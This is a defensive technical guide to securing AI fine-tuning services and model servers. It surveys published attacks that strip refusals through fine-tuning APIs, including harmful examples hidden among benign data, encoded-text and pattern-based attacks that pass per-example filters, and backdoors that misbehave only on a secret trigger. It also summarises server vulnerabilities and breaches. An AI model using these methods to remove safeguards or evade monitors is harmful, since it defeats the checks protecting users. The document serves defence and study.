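In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2-Chat and used OpenAI's public API to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten harmful examples were enough to make both models comply with most harmful requests, including kinds not in the examples. The OpenAI job cost less than $0.20. The researchers got similar results with 10 to 100 examples that content filters did not flag. Fine-tuning on popular datasets with no harmful purpose also weakened refusals, though less severely.

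Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief based on this work, concludes that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is much closer to an open model in risk than its provider might suggest. However, the provider of a closed model can inspect a customer's data and delete the resulting model, while nobody can recall open weights after release. The difference in risk therefore depends on how well the provider's checks work.

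*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites work that found the harmless training examples that most weakened a model's safety tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematics, all of which are common in business data. A provider therefore needs checks that catch accidental damage by honest customers as well as attacks.

### Vetting the customer

Microsoft requires customers of its general fine-tuning service to have an Azure subscription, which is free to open, and a particular user role. The role helps a customer control which staff can train models, but gives Microsoft little evidence of whether the customer can be trusted. OpenAI's recent restrictions exclude organisations that have not used fine-tuning or have stopped using it, so they select for activity rather than trustworthiness.

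Vetting matters because any customer could carry out the attacks described below, which require only uploading training data and sending requests to the finished model. Verifying identities can stop a banned attacker from returning under another name, but it doesn't prevent harmless data from accidentally weakening refusals.

### Screening the data

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company checks training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before starting a fine-tuning job on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4. If the data exceeds a fixed severity level, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure. OpenAI also rejects datasets with too many examples that violate its policies.

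Moderation filters stop careless attackers, but they can flag the wrong examples. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) ran eight attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. The tool did flag 10.75% of HelpSteer, a public NVIDIA dataset used as harmless filler. In the attack that hid a few harmful examples among HelpSteer's, the tool flagged only harmless ones.

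*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial services more widely. The researchers, most of them at the safety organisation FAR.AI, fine-tuned five OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two "mini" versions), three of Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock, which hosted Claude, moderated the fine-tuning data, but Google's Vertex AI did not. The researchers sent each fine-tuned model 60 harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 (useless to a criminal) to 1 (as useful as possible).

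The strongest type of attack trained a model to be unusually susceptible to a particular jailbreak. It scored near the maximum on nearly every model, and each job cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. GPT-4.1 mini did worse on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, after the training, but most of the OpenAI models tested kept their scores. Prompt-only jailbreaks, by contrast, often make a model's answers less competent, which limits the harm.

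Because Google did not moderate fine-tuning data, the researchers could estimate how much a filter would help. A filter forces attackers to hide their harmful examples among harmless ones. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, a dataset of only harmful examples increased harmfulness by about 50 percentage points more than a mixed one. On the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points. Filtering would therefore have reduced the damage on both models, but by less on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was easier to corrupt.

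Any filter that judges one example at a time has a more basic limitation. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks in which every training example and every later exchange looks ordinary. The harmful information is in a pattern across many examples, so a stricter filter of the same kind would not detect it.

Davies and colleagues tested two new attacks on GPT-4o, using multiple-choice questions about homemade explosives. After fine-tuning through OpenAI's API with either attack, the model answered 98.4% of new questions correctly. They then added two monitors of their own, one for policy violations and one for anything suspicious. The monitors cut accuracy from 62.3% to 16.4% for one older attack and from 90.2% to 34.4% for another, both of which rely on encoded text. Accuracy with the new attacks was still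 96.7% and 82.0%.

The experiment shows a weakness in filters more than an immediate danger. An answer to a question with four options conveys at most two bits, so extracting long instructions this way would be slow. The attackers also had similar questions with known answers to train on. Davies and colleagues think other attacks are more practical. They recommend defences that examine many examples together, but found that an attacker can make the pattern harder to spot.

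### Training defensively

A provider can also change the training itself. *Antibody* (2026) describes a defence that begins before customers get access to the model and continues while the provider trains on their data. The aim is to weaken the influence of harmful examples without making the model worse at the customer's task. In simplified form, a training step changes the weights as follows:

w′ = w − η(c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + cₙgₙ)

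Here w stands for the weights, η for the step size, and g₁ to gₙ for the gradients from n examples, which show how to change the weights to fit each one. The numbers c₁ to cₙ set each example's influence. Ordinary training makes them equal, so one harmful example in a batch of ten has 10% of the influence. If the provider cuts that example's c to a tenth of the others', its influence falls to about 1%. The provider must first recognise the harmful example, which data filters also struggle to do. Preparing the model in advance, so that harmful examples change it less, avoids some of that difficulty.

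Other defences restrict how much training changes the first few tokens of each answer, where a refusal usually begins. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (Li, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this method and another that trains the model to associate a hidden marker with safe behaviour, using three open models with about 7 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4 filtered the data first.

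The defences worked well against an openly harmful dataset, with attack success rates between 0% and 16.4%. This may be partly because the filter could remove the data before training. Against a disguised dataset, the same defences allowed success rates between 81.3% and 99.1% when the attacker's request included a secret trigger phrase. Protecting the opening of an answer was not enough, because an answer can begin like a refusal and become harmful later. An attack counted as successful if any of five attempts produced a severely harmful answer, so the rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt. On OpenAI's own service, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time against both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

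Further training can also erode the defences built into a model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why this happens when an attacker has the weights and keeps training. A provider that keeps the weights can limit the erosion by capping the number of training steps. Murphy and colleagues' tests on two open models support such a cap, since more passes through the data and larger training steps generally made the models more harmful.

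If training weakens refusals, the provider can try to restore them. *SLDR* (2026) rescales the weights of each layer in turn, measures how much refusals change, and uses the results to choose which layers to repair. It assumes the provider has harmful requests paired with safe answers. Repair suits honest customers particularly well because the provider can fix their model instead of rejecting it.

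The provider should also consider what it reports during training. Fine-tuning services often return the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the examples. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which attackers used these values to improve prompt-injection attacks. The loss is a form of read access, so a provider's inventory should list it separately from the ability to train. Reporting the loss less precisely or less often would make it less useful to attackers, but it would also make it harder for customers to tell whether training is going well.

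### Testing the finished model

When a job finishes, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. Customers can also use versions saved after each of the last three passes through the data. A provider that offers such versions should test each one, because they may behave differently.

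Microsoft simulates conversations with the finished model and applies thresholds that customers can't change. It keeps only the verdict from these evaluations and does not store the training data as part of them. This protects customers' privacy, but if a harmful model passes, the evaluation record won't help investigators find out why.

Standard tests can miss a model that misbehaves only under certain conditions. Without the trigger, the disguised attack in Li, Wang and Li's experiments succeeded at most 2.1% of the time on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have found the model apparently about as safe as the original. The survey reports an earlier attack on GPT-4 that evaded all four layers of a defence: data screening, added safety examples, testing after training and filters on the answers.

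The provider can look inside the model for changes that its answers don't show. *CANARY* (2026) compares activations before and after fine-tuning, and uses a sparse autoencoder to separate safety-related changes from changes in style. According to the paper, harmful training leaves traces in the activations before it affects the text, and tests of the text can fail when only 1% to 5% of the training data is harmful. Outside customers can't run this check, but the provider already has the access it requires.

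Tests also reject models they should accept, or at least give inconsistent results. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a dataset had passed and then failed with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. Customers in another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, complained that OpenAI had rejected clean data without a useful explanation. More detailed explanations would help customers correct their data but also help attackers adjust theirs. A provider could resolve this by keeping automatic messages general and letting customers appeal to a person.

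### An auditing agent

Egler and colleagues' proposal combines several of these checks. Their auditing agent is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, that investigates each job before the provider releases the result. It can use six tools:

- reading individual training examples
- obtaining a summary of the whole dataset, which helps it find a few harmful examples among many
- sending the same request to the original and fine-tuned models and comparing their answers
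- running a benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- adapting that benchmark to a pattern in the training data, such as an unusual instruction or code
- running Python programs, mainly to encode requests and decode answers

The agent decides which tools to use and in what order, then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. If the agent notices an unusual phrase in the training data, it can add the phrase to a benchmark's harmful requests and see whether the model stops refusing. Adapting the benchmark in this way addresses the main weakness of standard tests.

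The researchers tested the agent on 13 models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight were attacks. Two of these used special instructions as jailbreaks, two used encoded text, and one hid harmful examples in a large harmless dataset. Another two used insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, and one of the resulting models misbehaved only after a trigger. The last attack used number sequences from a misaligned model, which can pass on that model's traits without any visible sign. Of the five benign models, two were trained on general instructions and the others on protein data, the Kashmiri language and insecure code for teaching.

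Each configuration audited every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign models. The table shows the share of attack audits that exceeded the risk threshold at different false-alarm rates.

| Tools available | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
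| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, queries and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, queries and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The best detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 56.2%. At this setting, the agent caught every type of attack at least once, including the two that used encoded text. It struggled most with the number sequences, where the data contained almost no sign of an attack.

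The detection rates in the table are uncertain. A 1% false-alarm rate means one alarm in 100 benign audits, so a single unusual audit can greatly change a result. Adding summaries appears to reduce detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then adding Python raises it to 56.2%. Yet all three configurations perform about equally well at a 5% false-alarm rate, so the differences in the middle column are weak evidence about which tools a provider should include.

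Combining audits may make the results more stable. In another test, a second agent reviewed ten audits of the same job and then investigated further. Each audit was limited to the training data and queries. The second agent detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A single audit of this kind cost about $1, so ten would cost at least $10 per job. The average training job cost $120, so this would be affordable for most paid services.

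Some false alarms revealed real problems. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. In such a case, the reviewer should probably repair the model, since the customer has done nothing wrong. Egler and colleagues also tried to distract the agent with misleading data and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker could succeed. Newer models might be better auditors, or they might flag harmless work more often, so a provider would need to measure the detection and false alarm rates again after changing the model.

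### Reviewing 10,000 jobs

Suppose a large provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, ten of them malicious, and uses the agent with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. The expected results are:

malicious jobs flagged = 10 × 0.562 ≈ 5.6

benign jobs flagged = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The agent flags about 106 jobs, of which only 5.3% are malicious, so human reviewers must examine about 19 flagged jobs for each attack they find. The agent fails to flag about four other attacks. If each review takes two hours, reviewing every flagged job takes about 211 hours, or just over five weeks for one full-time reviewer.

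Lowering the threshold would not be worth the extra reviews. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the agent would flag about 500 benign jobs and catch 6.0 attacks on average instead of 5.6. The provider would have to review about 400 more jobs to catch an average of 0.4 more attacks, or roughly 1,000 extra reviews per additional attack.

The workload could differ greatly from this estimate. With one false alarm in 100 audits, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or 3 to 540 benign jobs flagged. Even this range is too narrow, because the audits covered only five models and real customers will submit kinds of data that those models don't represent. The provider should therefore run the agent on past jobs that it believes were benign before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

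An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 56.2% chance of detection and the results are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one of three attempts will go undetected (1 − 0.562³ ≈ 0.82). Verifying customers' identities makes repeated attempts harder. When reviewers confirm an attack, they should look for related accounts and recheck earlier jobs from the same customer.

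### Filtering the model in use

A model that passes every earlier check can still show harmful behavior when someone uses it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. If its systems detect possible abuse, OpenAI may withhold an answer until further checks finish, and in high-confidence cases may block an individual user. Business customers can label requests with an identifier for each of their users, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole business.

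Filters on use have an advantage over tests before release because they can examine the trigger when an attacker sends it. But if they check each exchange separately, they have the same weakness as data filters. Davies and colleagues' monitors reduced the older attacks substantially but hardly affected one of the new ones. A provider could keep logs to look for patterns across a customer's requests, but it would have to search a lot of ordinary traffic to find them.

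The filters should run outside the model the customer trained. Training can remove the model's refusals, but it can't alter a separate program on the provider's servers. For the same reason, the provider shouldn't let a fine-tuned model judge whether its own answers are safe.

### What providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI is leaving the self-serve fine-tuning market. In May 2026, a participant in the forum discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* reported that only the GPT-4.1 models were available for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by scoring its answers. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on 23 October, and will retire GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, together with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. Existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January,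 so a model they train just before then may stay in service for little more than a week unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

Tessl, a software company, reports that OpenAI attributed the withdrawal to newer models, which reduce the need for fine-tuning. Security does not appear to be the stated reason, but the withdrawal will remove the models that researchers attacked most often through OpenAI's service.

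Microsoft still offers fine-tuning but restricts access to its most capable option more tightly. In February, it extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for existing customers (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as invitation only. Microsoft announced the GPT-5 service in May 2026. The published documentation for the data and model checks described above names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so it doesn't establish what Microsoft checks for GPT-5.

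Murphy and colleagues' account of Google and Anthropic dates from 2025 and may no longer be accurate. At that time, Google offered Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models through Vertex AI without moderating the training data, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was available through Bedrock with moderation. They warn that Google's separate Gemini API behaved quite differently from Vertex AI, so their results may not apply to it.

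Providers have acknowledged some of the weaknesses. One attack, in which the answer begins like a refusal, succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against Claude Haiku. OpenAI paid a $2,000 bug bounty for it, and Anthropic acknowledged it as a vulnerability, but neither response shows that the company fixed the problem. As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have published a retest showing that its service now stops the 2025 attacks.

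### Open, vetted, restricted or withdrawn

An open service lets customers adapt a model to specialised work without having to persuade the provider that they deserve access, which particularly helps small companies and independent researchers. Microsoft says that hundreds of customers have processed trillions of tokens with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Murphy and colleagues argue that a company should assume its safeguards will fail, and show before release that the model still couldn't cause severe harm. An open service is reasonable for a model that meets this standard, provided it has checks to catch accidents and ordinary abuse.

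Vetting customers suits more dangerous models. It discourages repeated attempts to evade screening, gives the provider someone to contact about a suspicious job and reduces the number of jobs to review. Someone can still steal a vetted customer's account, or the customer can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, so the provider still needs to test every job. Vetting also favours large, established companies. An invitation-only service should publish its criteria and offer a way to apply, otherwise access for useful research may depend on personal contacts. Evaluators who fine-tune models for safety tests need a separate arrangement, because their work may involve deliberately training a model not to refuse requests.

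Restricting the training method reduces what a customer can control. In Microsoft's reinforcement fine-tuning, customers supply prompts and a grader (a program or model that scores the answers) rather than conversations for the model to imitate. Code graders have no network access, so they can't easily send data elsewhere, and they are limited to 2 GB of memory and two minutes of runtime. A customer could still supply a grader that rewards harmful answers, so a provider would have to inspect the scoring rules as well as the prompts. The attacks described here used supervised fine-tuning, so they are little evidence of whether reinforcement fine-tuning is safer.

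Withdrawing fine-tuning access completely prevents misuse through fine-tuning jobs and saves the cost of reviewing them. For a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, it may be the only defensible choice until providers have better safeguards. However, customers lose models they paid to develop. Some may move to open models, where no provider screens the data or monitors how the model is used, so the overall risk could fall by less than the provider's own risk.

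Larkfield has 150 fine-tuning customers, few enough to vet individually. If each submits one job a month, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 unnecessary reviews a year, which one person could handle alongside other work. Larkfield could therefore keep the service for its current model if that model would not be dangerous without its refusals. It should reassess that danger before offering fine-tuning on a more capable model, because an agent that misses 44% of attacks is not a sufficient safeguard for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

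## Securing debugging and management endpoints

The debugging and management endpoints of a model server are meant for engineers on a trusted network, and many of these endpoints accept commands from anyone who can connect. Larkfield put its server's debug mode at the top of its list for this reason.

### What a model server exposes

Some endpoints only report information about the server, such as its health, workload and software version. Profilers record where the server spends its time, and vLLM advises against enabling them in production. Other endpoints load new weights or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. vLLM leaves adapter loading off by default and warns operators to restrict it to trusted administrators.

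Debugging tools can also reveal what users write. Some servers can return hidden states (activations) along with the generated text. SGLang, another open-source inference engine, documents a tool, MSProbe, that captures activations, weights and prompts. SGLang does not log request contents by default, but an operator can make it save every request to a file for later replay. This file needs the same protection as saved activations.

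A server may also accept raw embeddings, the lists of numbers that normally replace tokens at the model's first step. eSecurity Planet's *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* explains that this lets advanced applications send vectors they have already computed. Yang and colleagues recommend this kind of vector interface, but they did not study the risk that arises when the server must unpack a complex data file from a stranger. According to vLLM, a file of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes in memory, so it sets a default limit of 2 GiB.

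vLLM's API key does not protect every path, and one of the unprotected paths generates text. vLLM's optional gRPC port, a second way for programs to send it commands, has no authentication or encryption.

### Public cases in widely used software

Severity scores run from 0 to 10 and reflect how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much harm it can do. All but one of the flaws below can lead to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run their own program on the server. On a model server, such a program can generally read activations, copy weights and change either.

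| Flaw | Exposed function | Access needed | Severity | Fix | Known attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-62164 (November 2025) | Raw embeddings | Ability to send API requests | 8.8 | Version 0.11.1 | None as of 24 November 2025 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-15971 (July 2026) | Debug dumper | Network access to a server with the dumper's port set | 9.8 | Disputed | None confirmed |
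| SGLang, CVE-2026-15978 (July 2026) | Transfer of weights between machines | Network access to a server with no API keys set | 7.5 | Disputed | None confirmed |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-111391 (October 2026) | Debug dumper | As for the July dumper flaw | 9.2 | None listed | None listed |
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 (2023) | Job submission | Network access | 9.8 | None | Yes, in at least two campaigns |
| Ray, CVE-2025-62593 (2025) | Dashboard | A route through someone's web browser | 9.4 | Version 2.52.0 | Yes, confirmed in August 2026 |

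According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, the vLLM flaw arose because PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off a check on certain data by default and vLLM loaded customers' embeddings without an adequate check of its own. The score in OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) is based on an attacker with at least basic privileges, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* calls the path unauthenticated. Both can be right, because vLLM requires a key on this path only if the operator has set one. The entry on exploitation, from MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164*, is more than a year old.

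The July flaws in SGLang were among six that CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published on 30 July 2026. The dumper is a debugging tool that saves values from inside the running model. The flaw in weight transfer let an attacker copy all the model's weights, but it has the lowest score in the table because scores don't reflect the value of the stolen data. A provider should therefore not set its priorities by score alone.

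CERT/CC reported that it could not reach SGLang's maintainers and that no patches existed at publication. Wiz's *CVE-2026-15971*, an AI-generated entry from a security company, dates a patch to the same day and lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) recorded another flaw in the dumper, in versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22, so an operator who had upgraded to 0.5.16 on Wiz's advice would still have had a vulnerable dumper. Leaving the dumper's port unset avoids both flaws.

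Ray, a framework that spreads AI work across many machines, has the worst record of actual attacks. Anyone who can reach its job-submission interface can run a program on the cluster. Ray's maintainers consider this a feature because they intend Ray only for tightly controlled networks, and they have never directly fixed it. MITRE (2024) records that attackers used the interface on exposed servers to steal computing power and leak sensitive data. OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet* dates that campaign to between September 2023 and March 2024.

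*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, in which different attackers mined cryptocurrency and searched for credentials. It reports more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first study. Some of these were decoys set up by researchers, and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised. The maintainers' position is reasonable for a private network, but users have exposed Ray servers to the internet despite the warning in the documentation.

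The newer Ray flaw can matter even when the public can't reach the dashboard. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, reports that older versions did not adequately protect the dashboard against attacks through a browser. An engineer's browser can often reach internal systems, so a malicious web page may be able to reach them too. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that on 17 August 2026 CISA confirmed attacks and gave US federal agencies until 20 August to fix or stop using the software. Recorded Future's *CVE-2023-6019* (2023) gives an earlier flaw, in a profiling function on the same dashboard, a severity score of 9.8 and says version 2.8.1 fixed it.

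### The break-in at NEAR AI

On 8 November 2026, an attacker exploited a remote code execution flaw in SGLang at NEAR AI, which sells private access to open models. NEAR AI (2026) reported that the attacker gained control of one inference server and could have watched the requests the server processed that day. These included confidential requests, which the company runs inside protected hardware. The hardware did not protect these requests because SGLang was running inside it.

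The attacker used that server to reach other systems. They downloaded account details for about 100 users from a system behind a discontinued chat product, and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older deployment. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys. Both systems were left over from earlier products, so an inventory of access channels should include services that a provider has retired but not switched off.

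NEAR AI replaced its credentials, fixed all its inference servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted that the company had not identified the flaw by number, named the affected versions or said whether SGLang had released a fix. Other operators couldn't tell from the company's account whether their own servers were vulnerable, and no public information links the break-in to any of the flaws in the table.

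### Recurring faults

Many management endpoints require no authentication unless the operator adds it. SGLang's *RL Admin Control* says that the administrative endpoints of SGLang-Omni, a related server, are open by default "for backward compatibility". The main SGLang server is now stricter. According to its documentation, administrative endpoints such as the one that loads weights refuse every request unless the operator has set an admin API key.

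Setting a key helps only if it is secret. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests to models. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, 294 of which accepted "sk-1234" as the admin key. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) describes a wider scan by a VPN company, which found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a login at the web level. Some of the others may have been public on purpose.

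Internal ports are often reachable from other machines without the operator's knowledge. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (May 2026) described an internal scheduler that listened on all of a machine's network connections by default. The vLLM project warns that PyTorch can open such a port even when vLLM runs on a single machine. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (October 2026) describes a flaw in LMCache, an add-on with its own internal server, which accepted commands from anyone who could reach it. No fix existed when the article appeared.

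Many of these exposed endpoints allow remote code execution because they load data unsafely. Three of the nine SGLang flaws that CERT/CC published in May and July involved the unsafe pickle format. They affected adapter loading, weight loading and messages to the scheduler. SGLang's maintainers had begun replacing pickle with a safer format, but the setting that allowed pickle was still on by default in July.

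There is less evidence about debug settings left on in production, since none of the scans above counted how many production servers have them on. The dumper flaws affect only servers where someone has set the dumper's port, and vLLM's most dangerous endpoints appear only in development mode. A provider can easily check its own servers and has little reason to leave these settings on.

### Services that run researchers' code

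Some services are designed to let outsiders work on a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in Boston, runs large open models that many researchers couldn't run themselves. Researchers write experiments with nnsight, a Python library that sends each experiment to NDIF's servers and returns the results. Several people can share one loaded model. In the design the project published in 2024, nnsight sends an "intervention graph", which describes the activations to read or change and the calculations to perform on them.

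Such a graph makes code easier to restrict, because a server can compare each operation with an approved list before running anything. The server still needs limits on memory and time, since approved operations can be very large. Ordinary Python gives researchers more freedom, but the server then needs a sandbox, an environment that isolates the code from files, networks and other users' data.

SGLang has an option that lets a request include a Python object to adjust the scores of possible next tokens. According to CERT/CC's May notice, the server loaded these objects without validation, so anyone who could reach a server with the option on could run code there. A sandbox can also be incomplete. vLLM's demonstration tool for running code uses a container, which isolates a program from most of the machine, but by default the container may still reach the internal network.

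Even when users' code is restricted, one user of a vLLM server can test guesses about the start of another's prompt by timing responses. vLLM stores its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way, so the second answer begins sooner if the guess is right. In research that vLLM cites, this signal was almost perfectly reliable for openings of only eight tokens. Operators can prevent this by adding a secret value, called a cache salt, to each user's or group's requests, so that only requests with the same value share stored calculations. The server then reuses fewer calculations and runs less efficiently.

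A shared service that permits steering needs the same separation to return correct results. If the server stored calculations from a steered request and reused them for someone else, the second user would get answers from a partly steered model. The operator can test for this by steering strongly from one account and checking that another account's answers to fixed prompts don't change.

Ray is a poor boundary between researchers who don't trust one another. According to vLLM's documentation, anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on any machine in it. By default, vLLM also copies most of the main program's settings to the other machines, and these can include cloud storage passwords. A shared service should therefore give each group its own cluster or prevent users' code from reaching Ray.

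### Hardening a server, step by step

Larkfield should normally take the steps below in order. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in software it runs, it should patch that flaw first.

Larkfield begins by separating the management network. A firewall should block every port except the one that serves customers, and only named machines should be able to reach the internal ports. This isn't enough for vLLM, which serves text generation and many management commands through the same port. The vLLM project recommends a reverse proxy, a program that receives all requests first and forwards only those on an approved list. NVIDIA's Dynamo, another serving system, makes the separation easier. According to NVIDIA, it puts profiling and weight updates on a separate system server, whose port is off by default.

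To check this step, an engineer tries to reach every port and management path in the inventory from where a customer would connect and from an ordinary office laptop. Only approved connections should succeed. The engineer should also try to connect from the model server to the company's other systems, because the intruder at NEAR AI moved in that direction.

Next, Larkfield requires authentication on the endpoints that remain, with separate keys for customers and administrators. To test this, it should send each management command with no key, then with a customer's key, then with any example key from the documentation. The server should refuse all three. Larkfield should run this test on a copy of the service, since a command that wrongly succeeds could pause the server or replace its weights. Larkfield should also check the server's status pages for leaked secrets. One of the July flaws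 in SGLang revealed keys through a status page when the operator had set only the administrator's key.

The reverse proxy needs to be secured as carefully as the server behind it. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks in which intruders exploited exposed LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency. A gateway often holds keys to several models, so it can be a more valuable target than any one of them.

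Larkfield then removes functions that production doesn't need, such as development mode, profilers, the dumper, runtime adapter loading and raw embeddings. Removing the code is safer than switching it off, because nobody can turn it back on by mistake. But Larkfield would have to maintain its own version of the software, which could delay security patches. A small company may do better to keep the standard version, switch the functions off and have its deployment system reject any configuration that turns them on. Either way, the company can check the result by comparing the paths that the running server offers with the approved list. Engineers can keep their debugging tools on a separate copy of the server that never receives customers' requests.

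Patching has to cover add-ons and shared components as well as the inference engine, since the vLLM flaw depended on a change in PyTorch. Engineers can verify a patch by checking the version on each running server, because a server that hasn't been restarted since an update may still run old code. Version numbers aren't enough when sources disagree about a fix, as they did for SGLang in July. If no reliable fix exists, Larkfield should disable the affected function. If it needs that function, it should either let only a few trusted machines connect to the server or take the server offline.

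Finally, Larkfield scans its own addresses from outside its network after every deployment and at least once a week. Any endpoint that responds should already be in the inventory. Larkfield can test the scan by opening a harmless port without telling the person who runs the scan, then checking whether the port appears in the results. An external scan will not find a flaw in a function that Larkfield offers on purpose, such as raw embeddings. To limit the damage from such a flaw, the model server should hold only the credentials it needs, and no keys to other customers' data or older products.

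## Deciding which staff and AI agents may hold access

After Larkfield has closed its ports and changed its keys, it has to decide who gets the new keys. Much of the published thinking on this question comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organisation RAND (2024) that included interviews with 32 experts on security and AI. The study defines five security levels. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system that reaches only level 2. Level 3 is the first designed to stop them, and its controls also hinder outsiders who take over an employee's account.

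### What each role needs

Permissions should follow the work a person does, because two people with the title "engineer" may need entirely different channels. At a company like Larkfield, the division might look like this:

| Role | Needs | Can normally do without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability researchers, who study how the model works inside | Reading and changing activations on a research copy | Customers' prompts, copies of the weights, any control over the public model |
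| Training engineers | Changing the weights of models in training | Loading weights onto public servers |
| Reliability staff, who keep the service running | Restarting servers and installing approved versions | Activations, steering settings, the contents of requests |
| Safety testers | Queries to the exact version awaiting release, plus test copies they can steer, retrain or run without filters | Changing the version they are judging |

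Nobody in the table needs every channel. In a small company, one person may hold two roles, as long as they don't hold both for the same change.

Most of these needs concern copies of the model that no customer uses. RAND's level 3 allows separate copies for training, research and production, but only in a few centrally managed places, and employees can't make more. These limits are meant to leave a thief fewer targets. Keeping the copies separate also keeps mistakes inside the company. It doesn't make the research copy less valuable to steal, so that copy needs the same protection as the production copy.

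For the separation to work, no research account should have access to the public servers. New weights and steering settings should reach those servers only through a deployment system that accepts approved releases. RAND also recommends keeping a read-only reference copy of security-relevant software and frequently comparing the running software with it. Larkfield could add the vector, strength and layers of any approved steering to that reference, so that the comparison would reveal an unapproved setting.

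### Approval, separation and expiry

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Someone who steals one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights alone. RAND applies a similar rule to changes in sensitive code and warns against ways around it, such as a "force submit" button or direct editing of the files. Two-person approval also fails if the second person approves every request.

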